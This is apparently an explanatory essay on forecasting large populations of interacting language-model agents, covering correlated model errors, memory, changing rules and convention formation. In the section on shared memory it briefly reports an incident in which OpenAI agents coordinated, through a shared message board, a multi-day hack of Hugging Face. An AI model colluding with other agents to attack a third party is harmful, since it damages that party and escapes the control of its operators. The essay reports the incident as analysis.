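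Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models on one leaderboard gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. However, more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

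Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging them reduces the error variance to (1 + 2r)/3 of a single forecast's. This is 33% for independent forecasts, 47% for r = 0.2, and 85% for r = 0.77, so the three models together are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

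Shared mistakes make it harder for one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An AI reviewer may therefore miss many errors in code that another AI wrote.

This gives the reply from noise some support, because other models repair less than their number would lead one to expect. But when every model makes the same mistake every time, the resulting bias can have large, predictable effects, unlike random noise. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

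### How much of the past still matters

Some experimental populations have very little memory. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes agents that choose between two words and remember a limited number of recent exchanges. An agent remembers its own word and its partner's, so there are four possibilities for each exchange. An agent that remembers up to five exchanges has 1,365 possible memories, including the shorter ones it has before its fifth exchange. When everyone can interact with everyone else, a forecaster can track the share of agents with each memory instead of simulating every agent. This takes 1,365 numbers, whether there are a thousand agents or a million.

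Agents that share files can have far more memory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. A hypothetical board holding 70,000 items of 1,000 characters each, at eight bits per character, would store 560 million bits. Even if only a thousandth of those bits could influence later behaviour, the number of possible states would have more than 160,000 digits.

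Prediction becomes hard if agents use their memory for long computations and act on the results. A large memory alone is not enough. An archive that nobody edits or reads may hold billions of bits, but its future is trivial to predict. How often real agents use memory this way is an open question, and Wolfram's remark about shallow computation suggests that language models may rarely do so without running code.

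Some kinds of information last much longer than others:

| Information | What usually happens to it |
|---|---|
| Wording of a message that agents keep rewriting | It drifts towards the models' preferred style. |
| One agent's random choice | It disappears unless a record keeps it or other agents copy it. |
| Order in which messages arrive | It disappears unless a log records it or it affects a result. |
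| A shared convention | It lasts until a large enough group promotes another. |
| Code, account balances and logs | They last as long as the system repairs them and nobody deletes or changes them. |

Information can move from fragile forms to durable ones. Suppose two agents bid the same price for the last item in a shop, and a random delay of a millisecond decides who gets it. The length of the delay is soon lost, but the two account balances record its effect. Noise in an AI ecosystem therefore does not reliably erase the past. It removes many details, but repaired records can preserve others for as long as people maintain them.

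### When the rules keep changing

The theorems about long-run statistics describe a system that follows the same rule forever, with noise of a fixed kind. *Games between Programs* (Wolfram, 2026) makes a similar simplification by having two programs compete repeatedly, each with a fixed strategy for responding to past actions. But AI developers regularly replace their models, and a new model may respond differently to the same files.

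Suppose an ecosystem needs ten years to approach its long-run distribution, but developers replace its models every year. It will never get close to the long-run distribution of any one set of models. The records left by one generation become the starting state of the next, so the past can matter even if its effects would eventually have disappeared had any one generation kept running.

People also keep adding instructions, data and money. They respond to what agents do, and sometimes to the forecasts themselves, and nobody has a program that describes their behaviour. A forecaster therefore cannot treat their input as random noise with known probabilities. The theorems of Braverman and colleagues do not cover this case, because they require a known, computable rule. *Bounded Alignment* adds that an agent's values may change as it learns.

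New computers can also join an ecosystem and add storage. The argument that finite systems are decidable requires a fixed limit on storage. If storage could grow forever, undecidability could return, even though storage would be finite at any given time. No real network can grow without limit, so this matters only in principle.

Open boundaries also weaken the case for undecidability. The reduction to the halting problem assumes that an agent runs its simulation undisturbed, but an operator can interrupt the agent, edit its files or switch it off. So neither set of theorems settles how predictable a real ecosystem is.

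### Forecasts that remain possible

Forecasters can still predict some features of a whole population. In Tanaka's model with two labels, the probability that the first one wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)).

Here N is the number of agents, m is the number of labels in each message, and h measures a bias towards the first label. If h = 0.01, a speaker that would otherwise choose each label half the time chooses the first one 50.25% of the time. With α = 0.2 and one label per message, the first label wins about 60% of the time among 8 agents, 98% among 80, and almost certainly among 800.

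An experiment with GPT-4o showed the same pattern. The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "cat" won consistently with 800. The uncertainty in small groups comes from randomness, not computational irreducibility. A short formula gives the odds, but even an exact simulation would not reveal the winner unless it used the same random numbers.

The number of agents needed to make the winning word predictable varies widely. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that two agents were enough for one model and pair of words, while for another combination chance still mattered with about 10,000 agents. For one pair of words, Llama preferred one word when tested alone, but groups of six or more favoured the other. Testing a model alone can therefore give the wrong forecast for a population.

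*Indirect tipping* likewise reports that the critical mass for changing a convention can vary substantially between runs in small populations. In large populations, the critical mass is well defined, and equations for the average behaviour predict it accurately.

De Nobili and colleagues derived a condition for agreement from two measured rates, the probability π that a listener says yes to a word it already has and the probability φ that it says yes to a new one. The population should reach agreement if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive. For example, π = 0.9 and φ = 0.2 give 1.3, which predicts agreement. The condition seems to be only approximate. For Phi-3 at a temperature of 2, the reported rates of about 0.3 and 0.04 give −0.18, but its agents' lists still shrank to about one word.

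How long agents take to agree depends on the rules of the game. In Tanaka's experiments, doubling the number of agents roughly quadrupled the number of exchanges. In the classic naming game, which has no language models, doubling the number of agents multiplies the exchanges by about 2.8. A forecaster would therefore have to measure how agreement time grows with the number of agents for each type of system. Real ecosystems are harder to forecast than these games because they mix different models, tasks and patterns of contact.

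Some predictions require no knowledge of how the agents behave. Suppose a bank's payment software rejects every transfer above $1,000. If the software works correctly and the agents cannot change or bypass it, no transfer will exceed $1,000, whatever the agents compute. This is a simple example of what Wolfram calls a pocket of reducibility.
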